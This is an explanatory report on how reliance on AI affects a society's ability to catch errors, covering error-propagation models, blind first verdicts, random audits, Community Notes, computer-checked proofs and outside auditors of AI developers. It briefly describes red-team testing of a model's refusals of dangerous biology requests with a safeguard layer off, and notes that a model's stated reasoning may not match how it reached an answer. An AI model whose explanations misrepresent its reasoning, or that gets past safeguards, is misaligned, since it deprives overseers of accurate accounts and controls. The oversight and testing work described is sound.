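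This result depends on the global AI being unable to adjust its weights by topic, whereas a real developer could give local patients more weight on questions about their hospital. The local aggregators also have an advantage because they take input only from the right people from the start. No new evidence arrives in the model, so nobody can correct a mistaken consensus by going to look. In a real network, new first-hand reports could correct it, as long as people kept writing them.

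Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study whether errors in such a loop fade or grow. On average, in their model,

e(t+1) = (1 − δ)·[(1 − μ)·α·e(t) + μ·q(t)]

q(t+1) = γ·q(t) + (1 − γ)·e(t)

where e measures how far people's beliefs are from the truth, and q does the same for the AI's output. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Errors grow by a factor α as people pass them on, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ. When the AI retrains, it keeps a share γ of its previous error and takes the rest from society.

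If nobody filters the AI's output, these equations imply that errors die out only when

(1 − δ)·[(1 − μ)·α + μ] < 1.

Suppose people get half of their information from AI, and errors grow by 20% as people pass them on. If checking removes 10% of the error in each period, the left-hand side is 0.99 and errors slowly fade. If checking removes only 5%, it is 1.045 and errors keep growing. A small decline in checking can therefore make errors accumulate in a society that used to correct them.

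More use of AI does not by itself cause this. With no AI and 10% checking, the left-hand side would be 1.08, so errors would grow faster. Unlike the people in these equations, the AI invents no new errors and does not exaggerate the ones it passes on. The equations show a risk from AI only if one adds that it makes its own mistakes or leads people to check less.

### An AI that makes different mistakes from people

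By the same arithmetic, adding an AI to a human panel can help, because an AI that fails on different cases from people can catch errors that all of them miss. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. People working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone.

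People and AI can also catch different kinds of errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The agents corrected the scientist's slips, including the wrong data folder and a number off by a factor of ten. The scientist more often noticed results that made no physical sense. For example, the lead agent had checked the setting and confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart.

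Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error. These figures describe one scientist at one facility, and an AI classified the events, though human reviewers and other models checked samples. The records include only errors that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many the scientist and the agents all missed, which is the number that matters most for the formula.

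An extra AI judge helps most if people record their own judgments first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and people who worked alone were both wrong on 22% of questions. On the rest, at least one was right, so comparing their answers could in principle have exposed any error. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions first, both were wrong on 28% of questions.

But a disagreement between a person and an AI doesn't show which is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairs, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever source was better on its own. A disagreement may be more useful as a reason to look again, but that takes time, and people working alone disagreed with Sonnet on at least 28% of questions.

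The benefit may also be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which an AI model scored below 70%. Where AI is nearly always right, people have fewer errors to catch. Shi and colleagues also propose asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice, but they did not test this. The people who worked alone never saw an AI's answer, so their results do not show how many would have given up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

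## Ways to keep checks independent of the AI

Shi and colleagues propose asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice. People can also practise without AI, search cases that the AI did not flag, rate what the AI writes, or have a computer test each step of its argument. These possible remedies address different failures, and all of them take somebody's time.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

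A radiologist examines a scan and records her verdict before seeing what the AI found. She may change her mind afterward, but she cannot delete the first verdict, which stays on file as an independent check. This procedure is meant to counter automation bias, but it gives up much of the time the AI could have saved because she has to examine every scan in full.

An expert's final verdict is no longer independent once she has seen the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, each extra point in the expert's first estimate raised the final one by 0.55 of a point, and each extra point in the AI's estimate raised it by 0.44. With the same first estimate, an AI figure 20 points higher would therefore have raised the final answer by about 9 points.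 The AI influenced the experts whether its advice made their estimates better or worse, and its influence seemed stronger under time pressure. Giving some weight to a second opinion is reasonable, since the experts could not know which estimate was closer. But a hospital that kept only the final answers would lose the record of what its experts thought on their own.

People who are sure of their first answer seem to resist the AI more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Someone who switched half the time at one level of confidence would switch 37% of the time when one point more confident. This resistance helps only if confident people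 tend to be right, and confidence was a poor guide for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

A hospital could compare the staff's first verdicts with the AI's and send disagreements to another doctor, who sees neither verdict. This could be expensive, since at the rate of disagreement in Shi and colleagues' study, 1,000 cases would need at least 280 further opinions. Doing this for a random tenth of cases would cost much less and still show how often the staff and the AI disagree.

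### Regular work without AI

To slow deskilling, an employer could switch the AI off for one day a week or one case in five. There is little evidence on how much unaided practice people need. The studies of Japanese and Polish endoscopists who alternated between working with and without AI had different results, but neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice.

Working without the AI some of the time might also make people less deferential to it when they do use it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model, rather than shows, that judges follow an algorithm's recommendations more readily when they see them in a larger share of their cases.

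Practising without AI on real patients could leave some polyps undetected. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they had gone without AI in one procedure out of five, they would have found polyps in about 38% of procedures overall, or in 15 fewer patients per 1,000. Doctors could instead practise on stored recordings for which the diagnosis is known. This takes staff time but puts no patient at risk, and the scores would show whether unaided skill was falling. However, it would not maintain the skill of handling the camera.

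### Searching the cases the AI did not flag

Reviewers who look only at what an AI flags will never find what it missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this problem for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States sometimes pay a household too much or too little. Experienced staff can correct these mistakes before payment, but they don't have time to check every detail of every case.

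The simulation compares three ways for staff to use their time. In risk-only review, a statistical model ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong, and staff search the riskiest cases first. In AI-only review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip, and staff check only the flags. In combined review, staff check all the flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

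The AI in the simulation is hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumes that it flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the file and that 80% of its flags point to real errors. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there. The AI cannot flag income that an applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

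Under these assumptions, staff who checked every flag would correct 64% of the detectable errors (80% of 80%) and none of the others. Suppose a state's errors amount to 10% of its benefits, with 6 points from detectable errors and 4 from information that applicants left out. AI-only review would remove 3.8 points and leave an error rate of 6.2%. Hiring more staff would not lower that rate, because they would have no flags left to check.

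Under a 2025 federal law, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above that level. The table shows how many of them each method brought below it.

| Assumptions | AI-only | Risk-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
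| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of real flagged errors, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Under the main assumptions, getting the error rate below 6% typically cost about seven times as much with risk-only review as with combined review. Neither cost includes building the AI. The target may also be harder to reach in practice, because the public data exclude households that turned out to be ineligible, which makes the starting error rates lower than the official ones.

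When staff are worse at correcting flagged errors, combined review helps fewer jurisdictions than risk-only review, because staff don't search flagged cases any further. Chohlas-Wood also tried a version in which staff searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually cost more. Both versions assume that staff search just as well when they know the AI found nothing. If they took the lack of a flag to mean there were no errors, ordinary searches would succeed less often.

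Combined review finds some of the errors the AI missed, but staff cannot use it to estimate how many remain, because they choose which unflagged cases to check by risk. They need a random sample for that estimate. Suppose an AI raises no flag in 9,000 cases, and auditors thoroughly check 300 of these at random and find 9 errors. The AI has probably missed about 270 errors, although the true number could be from roughly 140 to 500. The audit corrects only 9 of them, so its main use is to measure how well the AI works.

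State auditors already check a random sample of SNAP households every month, though the sample is drawn from all cases and not just unflagged ones. They re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and gather new information about its circumstances. These audits supplied the data for the simulation, including errors caused by unreported income. An agency that kept only the results of its AI-flagged reviews would have no record of such errors.

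### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts in a system called Community Notes. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour.

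Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the scoring rule. Software fits the following formula to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is how favourable ratings are in general, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The software infers the viewpoints of the rater (f_u) and the note (f_n) from past ratings, and these viewpoints roughly follow the political left and right. The product of f_u and f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note's score is i_n, the approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain, and a note generally needs a score above 0.4 to appear.

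Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If 90 raters at +1 call a note helpful and 10 at −1 call it unhelpful, the formula fits with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.1. The note stays hidden although 90% of raters liked it. If 90% of the raters on each side had liked it, f_n would be 0 and the score would be 0.5. (The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings.)

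AI-written notes do well under this rule. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI write 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI's notes more favourably on average. A smaller share of the AI's notes appeared publicly (13% against 18%), but they tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

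These ratings measure approval rather than accuracy. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate, but that study was published before AI writers joined. The largest AI writer now learns directly from approval. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run it for X, trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). The writer also deletes its own notes when as few as three early ratings suggest they will fail. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes rated helpful while using only 22% of all ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but if raters cannot spot a certain kind of false claim, the training does not teach the AI to avoid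 it.

Relying on a few AI writers also makes correlated errors more likely. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters can still reject these notes, but they read the AI's verdict before judging it, so their ratings are not strictly independent checks. A person who researched the post and wrote a note without reading the AI's would provide an independent check. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write another, but perhaps nobody would have written one even without the AI notes.

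So far, AI writers do not seem to have driven human writers away. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline, while AI output rose from 93 notes a month to about 8,000. But new human writers were already quitting sooner. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 40% of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in late 2024. They also report that people now write far fewer of the published notes than at the peak.

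An AI that answers people directly may do more harm to the network than one that writes notes for it. X users can ask Grok, the company's chatbot, whether a post is true. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's introduction. Something else could have caused this, but the result is consistent with the concern that people who get an answer from AI contribute less.

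More AI-written notes also need more raters. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months. In half of the "not helpful" ratings, the rater said the post didn't need a note, for instance because it was a joke. X has also tried having an AI draft notes and revise them in response to human suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made these notes more helpful, especially when the suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and a major reason was that too few people took part.

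### Proofs that a computer can check

Some arguments can be checked with very little trust in whoever wrote them. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. If a step does not follow, the program rejects the proof, however famous or persuasive its author. This also avoids the problem of reviewers who miss the same errors as the AI, at least for the steps of the proof. The main drawback is that the author must spell out steps that a mathematician would normally skip.

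Checking proofs by computer is most useful when they arrive faster than people can read them. Suppose a company posts 700 mathematics papers by an AI in one day, and 45% of them come with proof code that a computer can check. Anyone can run the code for those 315 papers, but somebody has to read the other 385, which would take 7,700 hours at 20 hours each. A proof checker also rejects any wrong sign that breaks a step, which a tired referee can easily miss, but it can test only the steps written in formal language.

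People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone might write it formally as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² at most 4". This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 5 and 11 would then meet the condition, because 5 − 11 counts as 0. The program would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would need little more than the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and it would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

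Reviewers need to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and look for added assumptions. Ideally, they would write down what the formal statement means before reading the AI's explanation. This review usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, but the reviewer must know the subject.

Software has the same weakness. A program can provably meet its written requirements and still mishandle refunds if the requirements omit them. No proof can establish that a hotel has thin walls either, so someone has to go there and listen.

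### Approving without checking

Many AI tools could stop and wait for a person to approve their work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a literature-review tool that required a person to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking on a scale from 1 to 5, and 35% answered 4 or 5.

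The study recorded what people said but not whether they skipped any checks, and it had no version without checkpoints for comparison. Some participants may also have thought "additional" meant checks beyond the compulsory ones. Still, a single confirmation was enough to pass each checkpoint, so an approval did not show that anybody had read the work.

A stronger checkpoint would make people do something that requires reading, such as opening a cited paper and finding the sentence that supports a claim. Islam and colleagues suggest saving these checks for the stages where an error would do the most damage. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think before accepting an AI's answer reduces over-reliance but is less popular with users. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions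 about diabetes more accurate. An employer could also plant a few known errors in the AI's work and count how many reviewers miss.

### Who would pay

Much of the benefit of a careful check goes to people other than the checker. An employer that gives its staff time to practise without AI may lose them to a competitor. X and its readers benefit from the volunteers' unpaid work on AI notes, which the R Street Institute values at $646,500 over seven months, assuming $15 an hour.

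SNAP had a similar problem. The federal government paid the full cost of benefits, so a state that spent its own money on preventing overpayments was mostly saving federal money. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which is $200 million for a state that issues $4 billion a year. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the reviews needed to get below 6% generally cost far less than the smallest penalty. But some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme instead, and a state that is safely below 6% has less reason to keep looking for errors.

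Another approach is to put the burden of checking a claim on whoever makes it. A journal that required computer-checked proofs would move much of the work from referees to authors, who gain most from publication. Legally required audits could similarly shift much of the burden to AI developers.

X already limits how much of its raters' time each AI writer can use. It scores a writer by taking the number of its recent notes that people rated helpful, subtracting the number they rated unhelpful, and dividing by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. This discourages careless notes, but it doesn't pay raters or bring in new ones. X could charge AI writers for each note and give the money to raters, but it would then have to prevent people from clicking through notes just to get paid.

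## Catching society's errors when AI exceeds human experts

Blind first verdicts, random audits and planted errors all depend on people who can recognise an AI's mistakes. That becomes harder when the AI is better than they are. Suppose an AI answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right 11 times out of 12. An expert who learns from this record will start to defer to the AI, even in the one disagreement in 12 when the expert is right.

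If enough experts make the same mistake, a whole society can go on acting on it. Societal error correction is a society's ability to notice and correct errors in its widely held beliefs and the systems it uses. Some researchers expect reliance on AI to weaken this ability even if AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts it replaces.

### The argument and its premises

The worry rests on four premises.

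1. People rely on AI for judgments that they cannot check themselves.
2. The networks and institutions that could test the AI lose members and skill.
3. The AI's remaining errors are common to many users and hard to see.
4. Rebuilding those networks takes longer than the errors need to do serious harm.

If all four are true, some of the AI's errors will do serious harm before anyone corrects them.

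The first premise was true of human experts long before AI. As Hardwig argued, laypeople cannot check an expert and depend on other experts to do it. AI changes this where it outperforms every human expert, because no human peer can then test its reasoning unaided. It has reached that point in parts of mathematics, but not in all skilled work. In those parts of mathematics, computers can check many proofs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

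Evidence for the second premise varies by network. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen almost to zero, though only partly because of AI, while studies of Wikipedia have found no clear fall in editing. Beginners who rely on AI seem to learn less, but there is little evidence that experienced professionals lose their skill.

The third premise has good support for present systems. Language models often fail on the same questions, and people who see an AI's answer first seem to catch fewer of its mistakes. But researchers could measure these effects only because they already knew the right answers. The claim that an AI that outperformed all experts would have the same kind of errors is a forecast.

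The fourth premise is also uncertain. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a community that falls below the tipping point never recovers its general knowledge, but nobody knows where that point lies in reality. The Chinese lender that had let an AI make all its decisions was able to recruit loan officers again, but a country that stopped training surgeons would need much longer to replace them.

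### Institutions that stop learning

Hartzog and Silbey (2026) defend a sweeping version of the second premise in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI damages institutions even when people use it exactly as its designers intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, law or journalism, rather than a particular hospital or newspaper.

They argue that a successor normally learns the job from the person who leaves and adapts it to new circumstances, and that this stops when an AI takes over the work. The remaining staff become less skilled and less valued if the AI is right, and somebody has to repair the damage if it is wrong. They also argue that AI removes moments when people reflect or object. A patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a medical bill may learn only that her costs have gone up, so she has nothing to contest. People who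 deal mainly with AI also get less practice at working with colleagues who disagree with them.

One of Hartzog and Silbey's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer warning that the United States had launched missiles. He disobeyed orders by not alerting his superiors, and the warning turned out to be a system error. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI could replace people like him, because it risks nothing and has no motive to challenge a superior. Courage may not be essential, though, since a second system that used different evidence might also have doubted the warning. Petrov caught the error because he formed his own judgment and was in a position to act on it.

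Parts of their case are already out of date. They write that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that AI has solved. Their point about handing on expertise does not depend on this claim. However, their evidence that institutions will fail is thin. They cite early research on skill loss and a survey of people who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work for the recipient. About half came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative, capable or reliable. The survey shows a real loss of trust between colleagues, but that is far from showing that institutions will fail.

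Schmitz and Bryson propose using AI in public offices only where a named person stays accountable and staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey discuss this proposal and expect such safeguards to erode, because people under pressure to save time and money take shortcuts.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that would apply even if AI made no factual errors. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote or take their business elsewhere, and partly because these systems could not run without human work and participation. As AI takes over that work, governments and firms need people less and have less reason to look after them. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others, for instance when economic power shapes politics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers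 as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

To get a mistake corrected, people must both notice it and have influence over someone who can fix it. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, merchants could discipline a corrupt judge because he needed their fees. People who found an error in an AI system but had no influence over its owner might report it and see nothing change. This loss of influence is a forecast, since firms and governments still depend heavily on human workers, customers and voters.

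### Proposals for AI that people can correct

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) propose ways to keep such systems open to correction. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and changes what people know or believe. An AI that runs its own experiments and publishes the results would qualify.

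Their central fear is that many such agents will learn from each other's output. In one of their examples, an agent preparing a report on the stock market finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other agents repeat it, so the story seems to have several independent sources. As the volume of AI output grows, people need AI to check it, and they could end up wholly dependent on AI in fields they no longer understand.

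Marchal and colleagues want agents to keep an audit trail that records what evidence and tools they used, how they weighed conflicting evidence, and what conditions would invalidate their conclusion. Those conditions are especially useful to a checker who knows less than the AI. For example, an agent that recommends a new drug might add that it would withdraw the advice if more than 2% of patients developed a rash, and a nurse can count rashes without understanding the pharmacology. Where agents know more than people do, nobody has known correct answers to compare theirs against, so Marchal and colleagues would also judge agents by whether their reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable.

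Other proposals concern records and human institutions. Digital credentials and signed logs would let people trace a claim back to the agent that first made it. If two trusted agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs, though this would help only if the third did not share the error. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of facts that people have vetted. In terms of the knowledge-collapse model, a sanctuary preserves existing knowledge but cannot add to it as the world changes. Marchal and colleagues therefore also call for investment in academics, journalists, librarians and others who produce new knowledge. They want the public to help decide how many errors are tolerable in fields such as medicine and law, and they want developers to log significant corrections publicly.

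The paper acknowledges several difficulties. A model's account of its reasoning may be plausible without matching how it reached the answer. Long explanations can make people trust an answer more, even if the explanations go unread. Tracing who wrote what could help governments spy on people. Loss of skill may take years to show up, by which time the AI under study will be obsolete.

### The case that AI will improve correction

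Optimists can point out that the old networks worked badly. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded by asking what they were comparing AI with. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI advice and no advice, so telling them that a competent lawyer would do better is little help. Perlman favours weighing the costs and benefits of each use of AI. Paul Horwitz describes the exchange in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution, because a society may be unable to restore an institution it has lost. But he points out that respect for institutional roles was declining before AI arrived.

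A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch, and it can search for errors where nobody was looking. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could check a financial adviser's recommendations for conflicts of interest, or argue the minority view in a group that agrees too readily. Correction can also be faster, because a developer can fix a fault for every user with one update, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors can take years.

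People can also notice many errors without expert help. Anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed. The worry applies mainly to harm that is slow or thinly spread, such as a drug that causes one extra heart attack per thousand patients. An AI that monitors medical records might detect such harm sooner than a network of doctors would.

Finally, AI systems could check each other, rereading every important claim whenever new evidence appears. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this is AI evaluating AI with no external standard of truth. A model that learned an error in training will repeat it when asked again. They propose instead writing down the unstated rules that a model seems to follow, such as when a programmer should give up speed for readable code, so that a person can inspect and endorse them. This would again require skilled people.

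Their objection is strong when the AI checker only reads and judges, but much weaker when the checker can run a test, because an experiment that doesn't replicate will fail no matter who runs it. AI checking is therefore most promising where tests are cheap, and least promising for questions such as which line of research deserves ten years of funding.

### When fewer errors do more harm

Whether fewer errors mean less harm depends on how long they last. A simple formula for the total is

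H = r · T · d,

where r is the number of new errors each year, T is the average number of years before someone detects and corrects one, and d is the damage that each uncorrected error does per year.

Suppose the experts who write a country's treatment guidelines make ten mistakes a year, and each mistake harms 100 patients a year for two years. So one year's mistakes eventually harm 2,000 people. An AI then takes over the job and makes only two mistakes a year.

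| | Mistakes per year (r) | Years each lasts (T) | Patients harmed per mistake per year (d) | Total harmed (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10 | 2 | 100 | 2,000 |
| AI, mistakes found as quickly | 2 | 2 | 100 | 400 |
| AI, mistakes found slowly | 2 | 15 | 100 | 3,000 |
| AI used three times as widely, mistakes found as quickly | 2 | 2 | 300 | 1,200 |
| AI used three times as widely, mistakes found more slowly | 2 | 5 | 300 | 3,000 |

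If the AI and the experts advise the same number of patients, the AI does more harm only if its mistakes last longer than ten years, five times as long as the experts' mistakes. If there is a fixed chance each year that someone finds a given mistake, that chance would have to fall from 50% to below 10%. This supports the optimists, because verification networks could decline a good deal before the AI became the worse choice. But if the AI's advice reaches three times as many patients, the limit falls to three years and four months.

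The formula also assumes that a mistake does the same damage every year. Suppose instead that each one harms 100 patients in its first year, 200 in its second and so on, as more hospitals build on it. The experts' mistakes would then harm 3,000 patients in total, and the AI's mistakes would harm more than that if they lasted longer than five years.

The average time to correct a mistake can hide the worst cases. If nine mistakes out of ten last one year and the tenth lasts 50, the average is 5.9 years, but the tenth does 85% of the damage. Until somebody found it, the statistics would include only the nine mistakes that were corrected within a year. Errors that all the checkers share are the most likely to last this long.

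Harm also continues after people detect a mistake, until someone can correct it. If people noticed the AI's mistakes after two years but needed another eight to train staff who could replace its advice, the mistakes would last ten years. A software update might fix the same fault in a week. The fourth premise therefore matters most for faults that the developer cannot or will not fix. Most of the experiments on human oversight measured how many errors people catch, not how long uncaught errors last, so they cannot provide realistic values of T.

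### How well AI judges research

AI systems need good judgment to check one another on questions that have no quick test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this judgment in AI safety research, which includes work on preventing AI systems from deceiving their users. A model is shown 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

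To find out, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept a preference only if the researcher was strongly confident in it and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not joined that discussion, scored the same proposal higher about 77% of the time, which serves as the human baseline.

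In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs of proposals, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, and almost no model clearly beat chance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions, which implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how directly a proposal answers the question.

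Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

The human baseline has its own weaknesses. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' agreement with each other was only 53%, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on a post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little room to think and no web search. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. An AI with better judgment than the experts would also disagree with them, and its low score would look like a failure.

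Other tests gave mixed results. *InsightPro* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-6 Astra and three human experts gave to 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, about the same as the experts' scores did with each other (0.57). The exception was soundness, which matters most for catching errors and on which the experts also agreed least. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used a much larger set of 25,139 expert ratings and found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts. AI also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, which is worrying in a system meant to check other AI.

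*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) evaluated proposed experiments by attempting them rather than relying on opinions about the proposals. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and then a separate AI system tried to run them all. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. Other models judged the results, so errors the models share could have affected this study too.

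On this evidence, AI is not yet ready to replace human reviewers of research, though it can produce many ideas that are worth testing.

### Auditors for AI developers

Governments are starting to arrange outside checks on the companies that build AI. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

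Illinois has gone further with a July 2026 law that requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of its kind.

An audit of internal controls examines whether a company has sound safety procedures and follows them. It does not show whether an AI gives millions of people the same bad advice about their medicines, so it could miss many of the errors in the four premises. To find those errors, specialists have to test the model itself.

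For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model would refuse dangerous requests about biology. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. In an early version with one layer of protection switched off, the model itself rarely refused one type of request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model to the public on 17 November. The versions with full protection had refused throughout, so the testers found a weakness in a backup before anyone needed it. They could find it only because OpenAI let them test versions that the public never sees.

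That test looked for a specific fault. Searching for unknown errors takes much more work, and the work grows as the AI improves. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a random sample, an auditor has to check about 300 answers if one in 100 is wrong, but about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. At 20 minutes per answer, the larger sample takes 1,000 hours. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors, that sample has to double to about 6,000 answers. Auditors can save time by concentrating on advice that could do the most damage, as long as they still check some answers at random for harms nobody expected.

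These figures show why auditors need to understand the field the AI advises on, such as medicine or law, as well as AI itself. They also need to practise judging cases without AI, or they may lose the skill they were hired for. Where the AI outperforms all of them, they can still check its predictions against later events, rerun its experiments and look for contradictions in its answers.

An auditor from a separate company is not fully independent if it uses the developer's model to grade that model's own answers, because it may repeat the model's mistakes. Auditors should write down their findings before they read the developer's explanation, and choose test questions that the developer has not seen. Using several firms with different methods would also help, because if two firms audited all six companies with the same tests, a fault those tests missed could go unnoticed at all six.

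Auditors also need to be able to report bad news without losing work. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one the following year. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, collect their fees from the developers and publish what they find.
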